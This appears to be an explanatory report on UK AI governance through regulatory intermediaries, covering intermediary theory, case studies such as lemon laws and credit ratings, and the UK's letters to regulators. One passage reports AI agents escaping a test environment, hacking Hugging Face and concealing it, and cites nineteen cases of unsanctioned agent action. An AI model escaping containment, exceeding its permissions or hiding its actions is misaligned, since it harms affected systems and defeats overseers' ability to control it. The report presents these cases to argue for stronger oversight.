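# Whether intermediary bodies can carry safety obligations for general-purpose AI across sectors

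## What are regulatory intermediaries, AI principles and general-purpose models?

A regulatory intermediary is a body that stands between a rule-maker and the people or firms that must follow the rule. It may interpret the rule, apply it, or monitor or certify compliance. Some governments now rely on such bodies to govern artificial intelligence (AI). These governments publish non-binding principles and leave existing regulators, trade associations and auditors to put them into practice. It is disputed whether this approach can keep the most capable AI models safe, largely because most regulators oversee one sector, while a single model can be used in every sector at once.

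### Rule-maker, intermediary and target

Car inspection is a familiar example. In Great Britain, most cars more than three years old must pass a yearly roadworthiness test, the MOT. A government agency writes the testing manual and authorises private garages to check each car's brakes, tyres and lights against it and pass or fail the car. The agency is the rule-maker, the garage is the intermediary, and the owner is the target, the person whose conduct the agency wants to change. The state gets thousands of inspectors it does not have to employ, but the garages have their own interests. A garage may earn money repairing a car it fails, or attract customers by being lenient.

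Regulatory intermediaries are third parties between regulators and those they regulate. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) focuses on them, whereas scholars had long treated regulation as a relationship between two parties. In this account, intermediaries supply expertise and feedback, help the regulated put rules into practice, monitor them, and build trust among everyone involved. The same journal issue, The ANNALS's *Regulation* (2017), includes cases from food safety, credit rating, medical devices and labour standards.

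An intermediary can be a public body. When a government department publishes AI principles and a financial regulator decides what they mean for banks, the regulator acts as an intermediary, even though the banks know it as a rule-maker. A trade association that turns the regulator's guidance into a code for its members is an intermediary further down the chain, as is an auditor who checks a bank against that code. The regulator, the association and the auditor can each alter the rule as they interpret or apply it.

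Car testing has legal backing. The manual is specific, an owner who drives without a valid test generally commits an offence, and the agency can withdraw a garage's authorisation. The UK's AI principles came with none of these.

### The five UK principles and their legal weight

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy), sets out five principles for every sector of the economy. In paraphrase they are:

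- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work safely, securely and reliably throughout their life, and those responsible should keep identifying, assessing and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should know how, when and why a system is in use, and should be able to understand how it reaches its decisions, to a degree that fits the risk.
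- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: there should be effective oversight of the supply and use of AI, with clear lines of responsibility from development through to use.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision or outcome that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

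The government issued these principles on a "non-statutory" basis, so no Act of Parliament obliges anyone to follow them. The UK government's *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024), a guidance paper, describes them as "voluntary" and lets each regulator decide how to consider them. It adds that some principles may not be relevant to some regulators. Firms are bound only by the laws that already covered them, and the white paper gave the public no new rights or routes to redress.

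The white paper illustrates this with an invented company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, which sells software that shortlists job applicants and may discriminate against groups that employers have tended to pass over. Under the framework, the government would encourage regulators, including those for equality and data protection, to publish joint guidance on checking for bias and handling complaints. If the company ignored the guidance and its software marked down women, a rejected applicant could bring a claim under the Equality Act 2010, but not for breach of the fairness principle. The principle's lack of legal force does little damage here because an older statute already prohibits the discrimination. Where no older statute applies, an affected person would have only a principle they could not enforce.

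According to the 2024 guidance, a regulator can hold a developer or deployer legally to account only if that company falls within its remit. Before the white paper, some regulators had told the government that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles. In the white paper, the government therefore expected to add a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them. A regulator under that duty could still consider a principle and conclude that its sector needed no action. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that, as of December 2026, the government was putting international agreement ahead of any dedicated AI law.

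### General-purpose models, developers and deployers

The most widely used definition of a general-purpose AI model comes from Article 3 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act. It covers models that show significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products, regardless of how the models reach the market. The Act mentions training on a large amount of data by self-supervision as one typical way to make such a model. In self-supervision, the model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts, so people do not have to label examples by hand. The definition excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

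The EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, written for New Zealand firms, explains that a system is a model plus other components, such as hardware, software and a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a language model. The same model can be used in different systems, just as the same engine can go into a van, a boat or a generator.

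The developer is the company that trains the model (the EU Act calls it the "provider"), and a frontier developer trains the most capable models. The deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own product, service or work. The UK's 2024 guidance also counts those who adapt or combine models as developers, so a hospital that customises a model could be both a developer and a deployer. A person chatting with an AI at home is neither, because the EU Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer.

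### One model in a hospital, a bank and a home

Suppose that a hospital, a bank and a company selling a home chatbot all build on the same model.

The hospital uses the model for triage, to read a patient's symptoms and records and suggest likely causes and treatments. The white paper gives a similar system as an example and notes that it may be unclear who is liable when the advice is wrong. The hospital can compare the model's suggestions with its own past cases and require a clinician to confirm each suggestion. The bank uses the model to sort loan applications. It needs to check whether the model rejects similar applicants at different rates by sex or ethnicity, and to give rejected applicants a reason and a person to complain to. At home, no clinician or loan officer reviews the chatbot's answer before the user reads it. The company behind the chatbot has to consider children, people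 in distress and people asking how much of a medicine is safe to take.

These are use-level duties, which are a deployer's obligations for one application of a model. They vary with the setting, which is why the white paper argues for regulating the use of AI rather than the technology. Software that spots superficial scratches on machinery is low-risk even inside critical infrastructure, and a clothing retailer's chatbot does not need the same rules as a diagnostic tool. On this view, regulators who know a field are the best judges of its risks, including the risk of failing to use a helpful tool. This is a good argument when the risk is a wrong diagnosis or an unfair loan.

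It works much less well for a different kind of risk. Suppose the same model can give an amateur real help in making a dangerous pathogen. The hospital's tests cover triage and would be very unlikely to reveal this, and the bank would have no reason to look. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training establishes a model's capabilities, every system built on the model inherits them, and no single application makes them visible. They give the example of a model's ability to produce sexual images of children, which depends on its training data and safety tuning, wherever in the world someone uses it.

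Risks of this kind call for model-level duties, which are obligations on the developer that concern the model itself, such as testing it before release. The developer knows how it trained the model and can change it for every customer at once, but it cannot know how a particular hospital refers its patients. Good work on the model therefore does not make up for neglect where the model is used, or vice versa.

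The EU's AI Act covers both levels. According to the European Commission, developers of models that carry "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, evaluate the models, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. Systemic risks are, roughly, those that are specific to the most capable models and can spread widely through the products built on them. Organisations that only use a model have no specific obligations about the model itself, as Callaghan Innovation points out, though the Act has other rules for how they use AI systems.

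British policy leans towards regulating AI where it is used. Asked in Parliament in May 2026 how the government would ensure that AI was developed responsibly, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan named three things, according to Westminster Brief: the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models with their developers' consent; a growing industry of firms that check AI systems; and "robust regulation at the point of use". None of the three puts a legal duty on the company that trains a model. That September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is drawn from both Houses, found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to spot risks or prevent harm.

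Britain is not unusual in this. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and only the EU placed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

### Six safety duties

The EU's list for developers overlaps heavily with *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that names ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The two sources, together with the concern for context in the UK's white paper, yield six duties that any arrangement for governing general-purpose models should be able to carry.

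1. Assess dangerous capabilities before release. The developer finds out whether the model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and does so before the public can use it.
2. Let outsiders check. People independent of the developer get enough access to test its safety claims for themselves.
3. Keep the model secure. The developer protects the model from theft and tampering, and keeps a model under test inside its test environment.
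4. Report serious incidents. Under the EU AI Act these are malfunctions or other incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.
5. Stop or withdraw an unsafe model. Somebody has the power to halt a release, or to take a model out of service afterwards, and is willing to use it.
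6. Fit each use to its setting. The deployer checks that the system suits its patients, borrowers or household users, and puts the right human supervision around it.

Assessment, outside checks and security fall mainly on the developer, while fitting a use to its setting falls mainly on the deployer. Reporting needs both. The hospital is likely to see the injured patient first, but only the developer, or an authority that collects reports, can notice that a bank and a chatbot company have met the same fault. Stopping is also divided, because a hospital can switch off its own tool but not the model running everywhere else. Even the developer may be unable to recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that such models are hard to control once released.

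Events in 2026 made these duties urgent. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing published in October, Rough (2026) reports that AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, escaped their test environment and reached the internet during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations that summer. They then hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. Schwab and colleagues report that AISI recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

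All of this happened during testing. No hospital, bank or household had deployed the agents, so a rule that applies only from the point of use would not have covered them. AISI cannot close this gap by itself because it is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release, or disclosure when something goes wrong. In Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), published in September, a government spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing framework will always be enough as AI becomes more capable.

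## How do intermediaries change the rules they apply?

Before a bank or hospital can comply with a principle such as "AI systems should be safe", someone must decide what the principle requires of it. The UK leaves much of that decision to intermediaries, who can make the rule stronger or weaker than the government intended. There is little direct evidence on AI yet, but researchers have studied how intermediaries apply rules in workplaces, car warranties and finance.

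### The regulator-intermediary-target model

Abbott and colleagues model regulation as running from regulator to intermediary to target. Any of the three can be a public or private body. The intermediary may or may not be formally appointed, and the rule can be a binding law or a voluntary standard.

Regulators look to intermediaries for expertise, independence, legitimacy among the people affected, and reach, meaning staff in the field and access to firms that the regulator would struggle to contact. An intermediary may have these qualities for one task and lack them for another. A medicines regulator may be expert in clinical trials but know little about how a language model behaves, so its record on trials is weak evidence of how well it understands language models.

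Intermediaries interpret rules, check compliance, write guides, train people, settle disputes and sometimes impose penalties. Abbott and colleagues expect regulators to use them most for interpretation when a rule is broad or ambiguous, or when it covers very different sectors. The UK's five principles meet both conditions.

*Enriching the RIT framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) stresses that much depends on who selects the intermediary and how. Fairtrade International, which sets standards for farm produce, hires a separate organisation to audit producers. Companies often pick their own external auditors, and a campaign group that monitors factories selects itself. The UK government did little selecting because it used existing regulators.

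Intermediaries also form chains. *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which uses private auditors to monitor food imports and lets other private bodies accredit those auditors. The agency therefore relies on both the accreditor's judgement of the auditor and the auditor's judgement of the food. Such chains can fail. In 2012, fire struck a Karachi factory that accredited private auditors had recently certified.

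### How a rule gains strength

An intermediary can add the detail that a general rule lacks. For example, a regulator that knows emergency medicine could define "safe" for triage software as a maximum rate of missed heart attacks, which is specific enough that a hospital could fail to meet it. If intermediaries are adding this kind of detail, their guidance should contain requirements that some firms do not yet meet, and we should see those firms change their practices.

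An inspector who visits a firm several times a year can also notice problems that a ministry would never hear about, and can advise the firm before anyone comes to harm. Intermediaries can also press firms to follow a voluntary rule by publicising breaches or withdrawing a certificate. Evidence that routine contact helps would be a record of faults that the regulator did not know about and that firms then fixed, ideally compared with the record of similar firms that had less contact.

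As intermediaries apply a rule, they learn where it is unclear or fits badly, and they can tell the rule-maker. Abbott and colleagues point out that an intermediary may filter firms' complaints usefully and shield the regulator from direct lobbying, or may quietly add requests of its own. Dated records would help to distinguish the two by showing whether each revision closed a gap that had already been reported. If the revisions only ever reduce the work of firms and auditors, lobbying is the more likely explanation.

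An intermediary can also make rules harder for a firm to weaken, because the firm must influence both the intermediary and the regulator, which watch each other. An intermediary giving a paying client a failing assessment, or publishing a finding that embarrasses the regulator, would be good evidence of this.

### How a rule loses substance

Capture, in Abbott and colleagues' broad sense, means that one party dominates another and restricts its freedom to do its regulatory job. A firm can capture an intermediary and influence the regulator through it. Firms sometimes set up a friendly intermediary themselves, such as an industry association whose members must follow the rule. An intermediary can capture a regulator that depends on its knowledge. A regulator can also dominate its intermediary, which may keep the intermediary faithful to the rule or merely give the public an illusion of action.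 To show capture, a researcher needs evidence of decisions that follow the dominant party's interests when the facts support a different decision, such as treating one firm more lightly than others for the same breach.

Payment can give an intermediary a conflict of interest even when no one controls it. Firms that choose and pay their own auditors can look for a lenient one, although professional reputation, accreditation and compulsory rotation may limit this. The clearest test is to change who pays the auditors and see whether their verdicts change, which researchers have tried in experiments.

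Box-ticking arises because some things are easier to check than others. Inspection firms prefer auditing documents to auditing sites because it costs less and gives more consistent results, and they urge regulators to write rules that suit document audits. The sign of box-ticking is a compliance score that rises while accidents or errors stay the same.

A rule can also change when the organisations that must follow it come to define what counts as compliance. This is harder to detect because nobody has to break the rule or bribe an inspector.

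### Edelman's account of organisations and the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known theory of this process and set it out in full in *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016). She called it "legal endogeneity", meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

Her main case is the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work but does not tell employers what structures to set up. Employers responded with visible measures such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and compliance offices. Lawyers advised that these would protect employers in court, and the structures spread until they seemed a normal part of good management. Inside firms, managers adapted them to business aims, sometimes treating a harassment complaint as a clash of personalities. Eventually employers' lawyers presented the structures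 in court, and judges began to accept them as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, found that judges did this more often as the structures became more common.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, tested whether judges' deference to employers' compliance structures affected who won discrimination cases. They drew a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in these cases from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded each structure that an opinion discussed and whether the judge had examined it. The researchers counted a judge as deferring when the judge treated a structure as a sign of non-discrimination without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not.

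In one case, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but still found for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do". In another case, a power company had refused to promote a woman because of a rule against employing relatives. The judge looked at how the company used the rule, found that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and decided for the woman.

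Each structure that a judge accepted without examining it cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. A structure that the judge had examined and found adequate cut them by about 70 per cent, so an unexamined structure protected an employer almost as well. By 1999, lower federal court judges were deferring to at least one structure in more than 35 per cent of opinions, up from 20 to 30 per cent in the 1970s and 1980s.

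These figures do not prove that the policies changed judges' minds, because a judge may have decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the pattern also held in a type of ruling where judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise sided with employees more often. They add that in either case the rulings suggest to other employers that an ineffective policy is enough.

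Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research in which plans with hiring or promotion targets that employers were accountable for brought more women and minorities into management, while diversity training did little. An AI developer's written safety policy could likewise affect practice or do little. To tell which, an auditor would need to know whether the policy had ever delayed a release or changed a model.

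### One law, two kinds of intermediary

Shauhin Talesh, a legal scholar, extended Edelman's theory from employers and courts to intermediary bodies. In *How Dispute Resolution System Design Matters*, Talesh (2012) compared how California and Vermont handled "lemon laws", which entitle a buyer to a refund or a new car if the manufacturer cannot fix a defect after a reasonable number of attempts. The two states had similar laws, but in California manufacturers paid outside organisations to run the hearings, while Vermont used a state-run board of three citizens, a car dealer and a technical expert.

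Talesh attended training sessions for California's arbitrators and interviewed people in both the California and Vermont systems. The California trainers gave arbitrators a manual with selected parts of the law and forbade them to do their own legal research. The trainers also told arbitrators not to investigate the facts, discouraged them from appointing technical experts, to save time, and said they could order another repair even when the buyer had met the legal test for a refund. Vermont's board members received the whole statute, asked their own questions and could consult the expert beside them when a manufacturer made a technical claim.

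Between 1996 and 2007, consumers won a refund or replacement far more often in Vermont than in California, where about half of the "wins" brought something less, such as another repair. Talesh does not claim that the type of forum caused the gap, because two states are a small sample and the cases may have differed. Similar shares of cases settled before a hearing (28 per cent in Vermont and 30 per cent in California), so settlement rates are less likely to explain the gap. Talesh and Alter (2020), who later observed hearings in the same forums, described the earlier argument about their effect on hearings as largely speculative. The evidence on training is stronger, because Talesh heard the trainers give the instructions.

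State officials in California certified and monitored the private programmes, but they complained to Talesh that they had little power to make manufacturers change them.

Talesh (2015) argues in *Rule-Intermediaries in Action* that intermediaries who interpret an ambiguous rule often end up making it, and two versions of the same right can then operate side by side. This does not always weaken the rule. In *How Legal Intermediaries Facilitate or Inhibit Social Change*, Talesh and Pélisse (2019) use examples from the United States and France to describe intermediaries who helped a law change society and others who hindered it. Intermediaries bring their own values to the rules they interpret, and in Vermont they included consumers.

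### Credit rating agencies and the cost of dependence

An intermediary that does its job badly can be hard to replace. *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck, 2017) examines how regulators tried, and largely failed, to replace credit rating agencies, the private firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts.

When a regulation refers to a credit rating, the rating agency's opinion determines what the law requires. For example, a regulator that wants banks to hold more money in reserve against risky bonds than against safe ones can base the requirement on the letter grades that agencies already publish. US regulators began to use ratings in the 1930s and relied on them much more from the 1970s, as financial markets became more complex. By 2004, at least eight federal statutes, some fifty federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws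 and regulations referred to them.

Since the 1970s, borrowers have paid credit rating agencies to rate their debt, and these fees make up most of the agencies' income. Ratings became too generous, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies greatly underestimated the risk of complex securities based on mortgages. Three firms held 95 per cent of the market, but more competition might have made things worse, because borrowers could have gone to whichever agency was most lenient.

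Congress then tried to remove credit ratings from federal rules. In early 2010, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still contained about 2,000 references to them. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed that year, gave every federal agency a year to replace the references in its own rules. By the end of 2016, regulators had effectively carried out only a minority of the Act's requirements on rating agencies.

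Regulators were used to rules that varied with risk, and they had no good substitute for the grades. Uniform reserve rules had encouraged banks to take bigger risks in the past, and regulators thought relying on market prices would amplify booms and busts. In some cases they let banks rate their own investments, but this gave the job to the firms being regulated, and smaller banks lacked the skill. A public rating agency would have been expensive to set up. The Federal Reserve said supervisors generally lacked the resources to rate individual assets regularly across hundreds of institutions.

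Kruck doubts that removing the references to ratings would have achieved much. An agency that has spent 25 years using the power a regulator gave it, along with its own reputation, to gain far more power is hardly hurt when the regulator takes the original power back. Investors kept using ratings after the crisis because other investors did. Revenue at Moody's, one of the three large agencies, rose from about $1.8 billion in 2008 to $3.5 billion in 2015. Regulators settled for supervising the agencies more closely, which may have strengthened them by giving them official recognition.

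In Kruck's account, an intermediary is hardest to remove if it had power of its own at the start, the regulator has given it a lot of authority, and the arrangement has lasted a long time. Meanwhile, the regulator neglects its own skills because it can use the intermediary's. A state that lacks expertise is therefore in a weak position from the beginning, because it may not recognise a bad judgement until the damage is done and cannot credibly threaten to dismiss the only people who can do the work. The strongest candidates are the most useful at first and the hardest to control later, which Kruck calls a selection dilemma. A government that licensed private companies to regulate AI developers would face the same dilemma.

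The comparison with AI has limits. Kruck's study covers the history of one industry, and Kruck calls for comparisons with cases in which regulators did regain control. Investors also relied on the rating agencies before the law made use of their ratings, whereas a new AI auditing firm has no such established users. But Kruck expects regulators to have most difficulty keeping up in technical fields that change quickly, as frontier AI plainly does. AISI can test models itself, which gives Britain some protection if regulators can draw on its skills when they need to check somebody else's work.

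### When to expect strengthening or dilution

The theories and cases lead to six predictions. Nobody has tested them as a set, and most of the evidence behind them comes from outside AI, so some may be wrong.

1. A rule keeps more of its substance when people can measure the result. *Let's Talk* (2019), an essay that applies Edelman's book to financial regulation, lists ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures and the presence of legal intermediaries as causes of symbolic compliance. A hospital can count missed diagnoses, but nobody can count the attacks that a good assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities prevented. Box-ticking should therefore be worse for the duty to assess capabilities than for the duty to fit each use to its setting.
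2. Intermediaries are more lenient when the firms they check choose and pay them. If verdicts stay the same when somebody else pays, this prediction is wrong.
3. A rule gains strength when a body with legal powers examines whether safety measures work. If that body asks only whether the measures exist, firms will tend to adopt the cheapest ones that pass.
4. Specialist detail helps only where the specialist understands the risk in question. Sector regulators should add most to use-level duties and much less to model-level ones.
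5. An intermediary stays closer to the rule's purpose when the people whom the rule protects take part in its decisions. Under the same rule, bodies with such members should reach different results from bodies without them.
6. A regulator keeps control of an intermediary only while it could manage without it. It needs staff who can repeat some of the intermediary's checks, or another body able to take over. If it has neither, even a serious failure is likely to end in closer supervision of the same intermediary.

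## How does the UK pass its AI principles to existing regulators?

The UK government asks regulators to apply its AI principles but does not compel them. Since 2022 it has published policy papers and guidance and sent two rounds of letters, without setting a penalty for regulators that did nothing. In 2024 ministers asked how regulators were handling the risks of AI in their sectors, but in 2026 they mainly asked for plans to help businesses adopt it.

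### From policy paper to published strategies

The process began in July 2022 with the policy paper *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. It proposed six principles (the white paper later merged two of them) and suggested that existing regulators interpret them for their own fields. It encouraged regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures first. The paper was a proposal for comment, so regulators faced no penalty for ignoring it.

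The March 2023 white paper made the idea official policy. The UK government expected regulators to issue practical guidance over the following year and promised a central government team to watch for risks that crossed sectors. It planned to consider the "due regard" duty if regulators did too little, but never introduced it. Many consultation respondents saw advantages in the duty. In its February 2024 response, the government said that a non-statutory approach offered "critical adaptability" and that it would keep the question under review.

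Around the same time, the government wrote to 13 regulators and to the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of the business department. It asked each to publish its strategic approach to AI by 30 April 2024 and let them decide the form and content. The public would be able to see which of them had not published one, but the response mentions no other consequence.

In guidance published alongside the response, the UK government told regulators how they might apply the principles. It encouraged them to promote understanding "rather than setting out step-by-step processes". It also suggested that they point firms to technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. That adds another intermediary, the standards body. Complying with a management standard can show that a firm has a process for finding faults, but the firm can still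 miss them, much as employers in the court cases studied by Krieger and colleagues had harassment policies that did not work.

The government planned a fuller second phase of guidance by summer 2024 and a third phase in which regulators might write joint guidance. A general election that July brought in a Labour government.

Regulators published strategies in the spring of 2024, so a request for a document can work without a penalty. Much of the content described powers they already had. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, pointed out that the five principles closely resemble those already in that law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) planned to put many AI medical products in a higher risk class, so that their makers would need an independent assessment before selling them. This would strengthen the requirements,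 but it builds on the risk classes in medical device law, so a regulator without such a law could not have done the same.

### The January 2026 letters

On 28 January 2026 the technology and business secretaries wrote to regulators again, with a request quite different from the one in 2024 (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*).

| | February 2024 | January 2026 |
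|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 13 regulators and one government office | 19 regulators |
| Deadline | 30 April 2024 | May 2026 |
| Suggested contents | Steps in line with the white paper; AI risks in the sector and the response to them; current skills compared with those needed; plans for the next 12 months | Guidance on how existing rules apply to AI; approvals that suit products which keep changing; access to anonymised or synthetic data; sandboxes where useful |
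| Regular reports | None specified | Yearly, on how the regulator has enabled AI-driven innovation and growth |
| Penalty | None stated | None stated |

The 2026 letter does not mention the five principles. It says that people will adopt AI only if they are confident it is safe, and some of its requests could help with safety. A developer can update a model after a regulator has approved a product built on it, so an approval process that handles updates would protect patients as well as speed up sales.

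The yearly report is more worrying because the letter asks for "transparent metrics" on growth and innovation, but not for a count of incidents or of unsafe products the regulator stopped. A regulator could therefore miss serious harm and still write a good report. If regulators respond to what ministers measure, as most organisations respond to their own targets, they will put more effort into approvals and adoption than into looking for faults.

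The list of recipients also changed. According to the UK government's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), the 19 regulators work in sectors where AI has the most potential. The additions include the water, rail and civil aviation regulators. Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting and online safety, received a letter in 2024 but is not on the 2026 list. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and the nuclear regulator are not on it either. This time the government chose its intermediaries by economic promise. Ofcom and the EHRC still have their legal powers, but the government has not asked them for a plan or a yearly report on AI under this scheme.

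Several regulators replied on time. Breeden and Woods (2026), deputy governors of the Bank of England, replied on 1 April that AI had been a focus of their work for several years. The Office of Rail and Road (2026) published its plan in May and described its role as enabling innovation "within established statutory frameworks". The ICO (2026) replied on 29 May, reporting progress on an AI strategy it had published the year before and setting out its plans for the next 12 months. As in 2024, these regulators relied largely on existing laws and programmes.

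In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had led the exercise, into the business department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Both ministers who had signed the letters left their posts, according to headlines carried with *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* (Jones, 2026). In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to another one (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). A statutory duty would have survived the reshuffle unchanged, but a request in a letter depends much more on somebody in government remembering to follow it up.

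### Who coordinates the regulators?

When many regulators interpret the same principle, they may contradict each other, or each may assume that another is handling a problem. The UK has tried to prevent this with a team inside government and a forum that regulators run themselves.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) dates from July 2020 and has four members: Ofcom, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority. Its joint teams share knowledge on subjects such as algorithms and encryption. In 2024 the government funded a pilot advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, that let businesses put a question to all four members at once. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from January, the technology minister Narayan (2026) cited the forum as evidence that regulators already collaborate extensively.

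The forum is useful to companies whose products raise both privacy and competition questions. But it has no medicines, workplace safety or education regulator as a member, and it cannot give its members orders. Four health bodies, including the MHRA, run a separate advice service for health. Elizabeth Denham, as outgoing information commissioner, called for firmer arrangements, telling MPs and peers that compulsory audits and legal gateways for sharing information would stop large technology companies from playing regulators off against one another.

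In 2024, the UK government described its "central function" as a team of specialists in risk, regulation and data science, based in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The team was to keep a register of AI risks across the whole economy, look for risks that fell between regulators, and judge whether the measures taken by government and regulators were working. The government also planned to set up a steering committee with the main regulators by spring 2024 and to review where regulators lacked powers.

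This team is the part of the UK system best placed to notice that a hospital and a bank have met the same fault in the same model. But it would have to be told about the faults, and the response gave it no power to demand reports from developers or to instruct a regulator. Its progress was already in question in February 2024, when a House of Lords (2024) report on large language models included a passage headed "Where are the central functions?". The team lost its parent department when DSIT was later abolished.

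### Sandboxes and the Regulating for Growth Bill

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) proposed one for AI products that current regulation holds back, in any sector. The government then announced broader powers of this kind in the Regulating for Growth Bill, included in the King's Speech of May 2026.

Under the powers described in the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the government could temporarily change or switch off legislation that blocks an innovation so that approved businesses could test their products on real customers. If a test showed that the new approach was safe and effective, the government could make the change permanent.

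Suppose medical software needs fresh approval after every significant change, while the model behind a hospital's triage tool improves every month. In a sandbox, the hospital could use each new version at once while a regulator compared its suggestions with clinicians' decisions. This could produce much better evidence about the rule than a consultation. Sandboxes work best for finding common errors, because a trial with a few thousand patients may well miss a failure that affects one in a million. The trial would also provide almost no evidence about whether the same model can help somebody attack a computer network.

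The sandbox powers could also weaken the principles by letting ministers suspend parts of older statutes. As the white paper's recruitment example showed, a principle protects people mainly when such a statute backs it. In the House of Lords in March 2026, a peer asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules that a sandbox could never modify. According to Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*, the minister promised "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety". Their strength depends on the bill's wording, since a safeguard that ministers can waive is much weaker than a list of laws they cannot modify.

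According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a second part of the bill would strengthen the duty of certain regulators, such as the Health and Safety Executive, to consider economic growth, and would let ministers give them "strategic steers". If this passes, some regulators will have a stronger legal duty to consider growth but still no legal duty to consider the AI principles. Many would keep the safety duties they already have under their own statutes. The imbalance would matter most where an AI risk falls outside those statutes, because the regulator would then have a legal reason to encourage the product and only a voluntary principle to weigh against it.

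The bill was not yet law in September 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), published on 7 September, said the sandbox powers were still to come through the bill and would be ready to use in 2027.

### Money, staff and technical skill

In its 2024 response, the government acknowledged that some regulators had the right expertise and others were "less prepared". It offered them £10 million to build tools and skills. Split equally among the 14 bodies that received letters, that would be about £700,000 each, enough for a small team of specialists for a few years at most. The government also said it would consider giving regulators more flexibility over pay, which may matter as much as the amount of funding because regulators compete with AI companies for the same people.

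In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for further support for regulators "commensurate to the scale of the task". It also suggested a levy on industry, Tech Monitor reported. A levy would make regulators less dependent on the Treasury, though a regulator funded by the firms it oversees may become reluctant to upset them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also concluded that existing regulators need significantly more money, AI expertise and powers.

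The EHRC enforces the equality law behind the fairness principle. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. That was the minimum it needed in 2012 to carry out its legal functions, and she said the freeze amounted to a 35 per cent cut. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that regulators at the session thought the law on AI discrimination was largely adequate, but they lacked the capacity to use it, so much of their enforcement came after the harm.

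The EHRC's frozen budget is a matter of fact, though it does not show that all regulators are short of funds, and a regulator asking for money has an interest in saying it needs more. The EHRC's difficulty is still hard to dismiss because it concerns discrimination, the kind of risk that the UK's approach should handle best. More money would not solve the other problem raised at the session, which is that the EHRC, the ICO and Ofcom can act only on how somebody deploys or uses AI. None of them can refuse a new AI product or require approval before its release.

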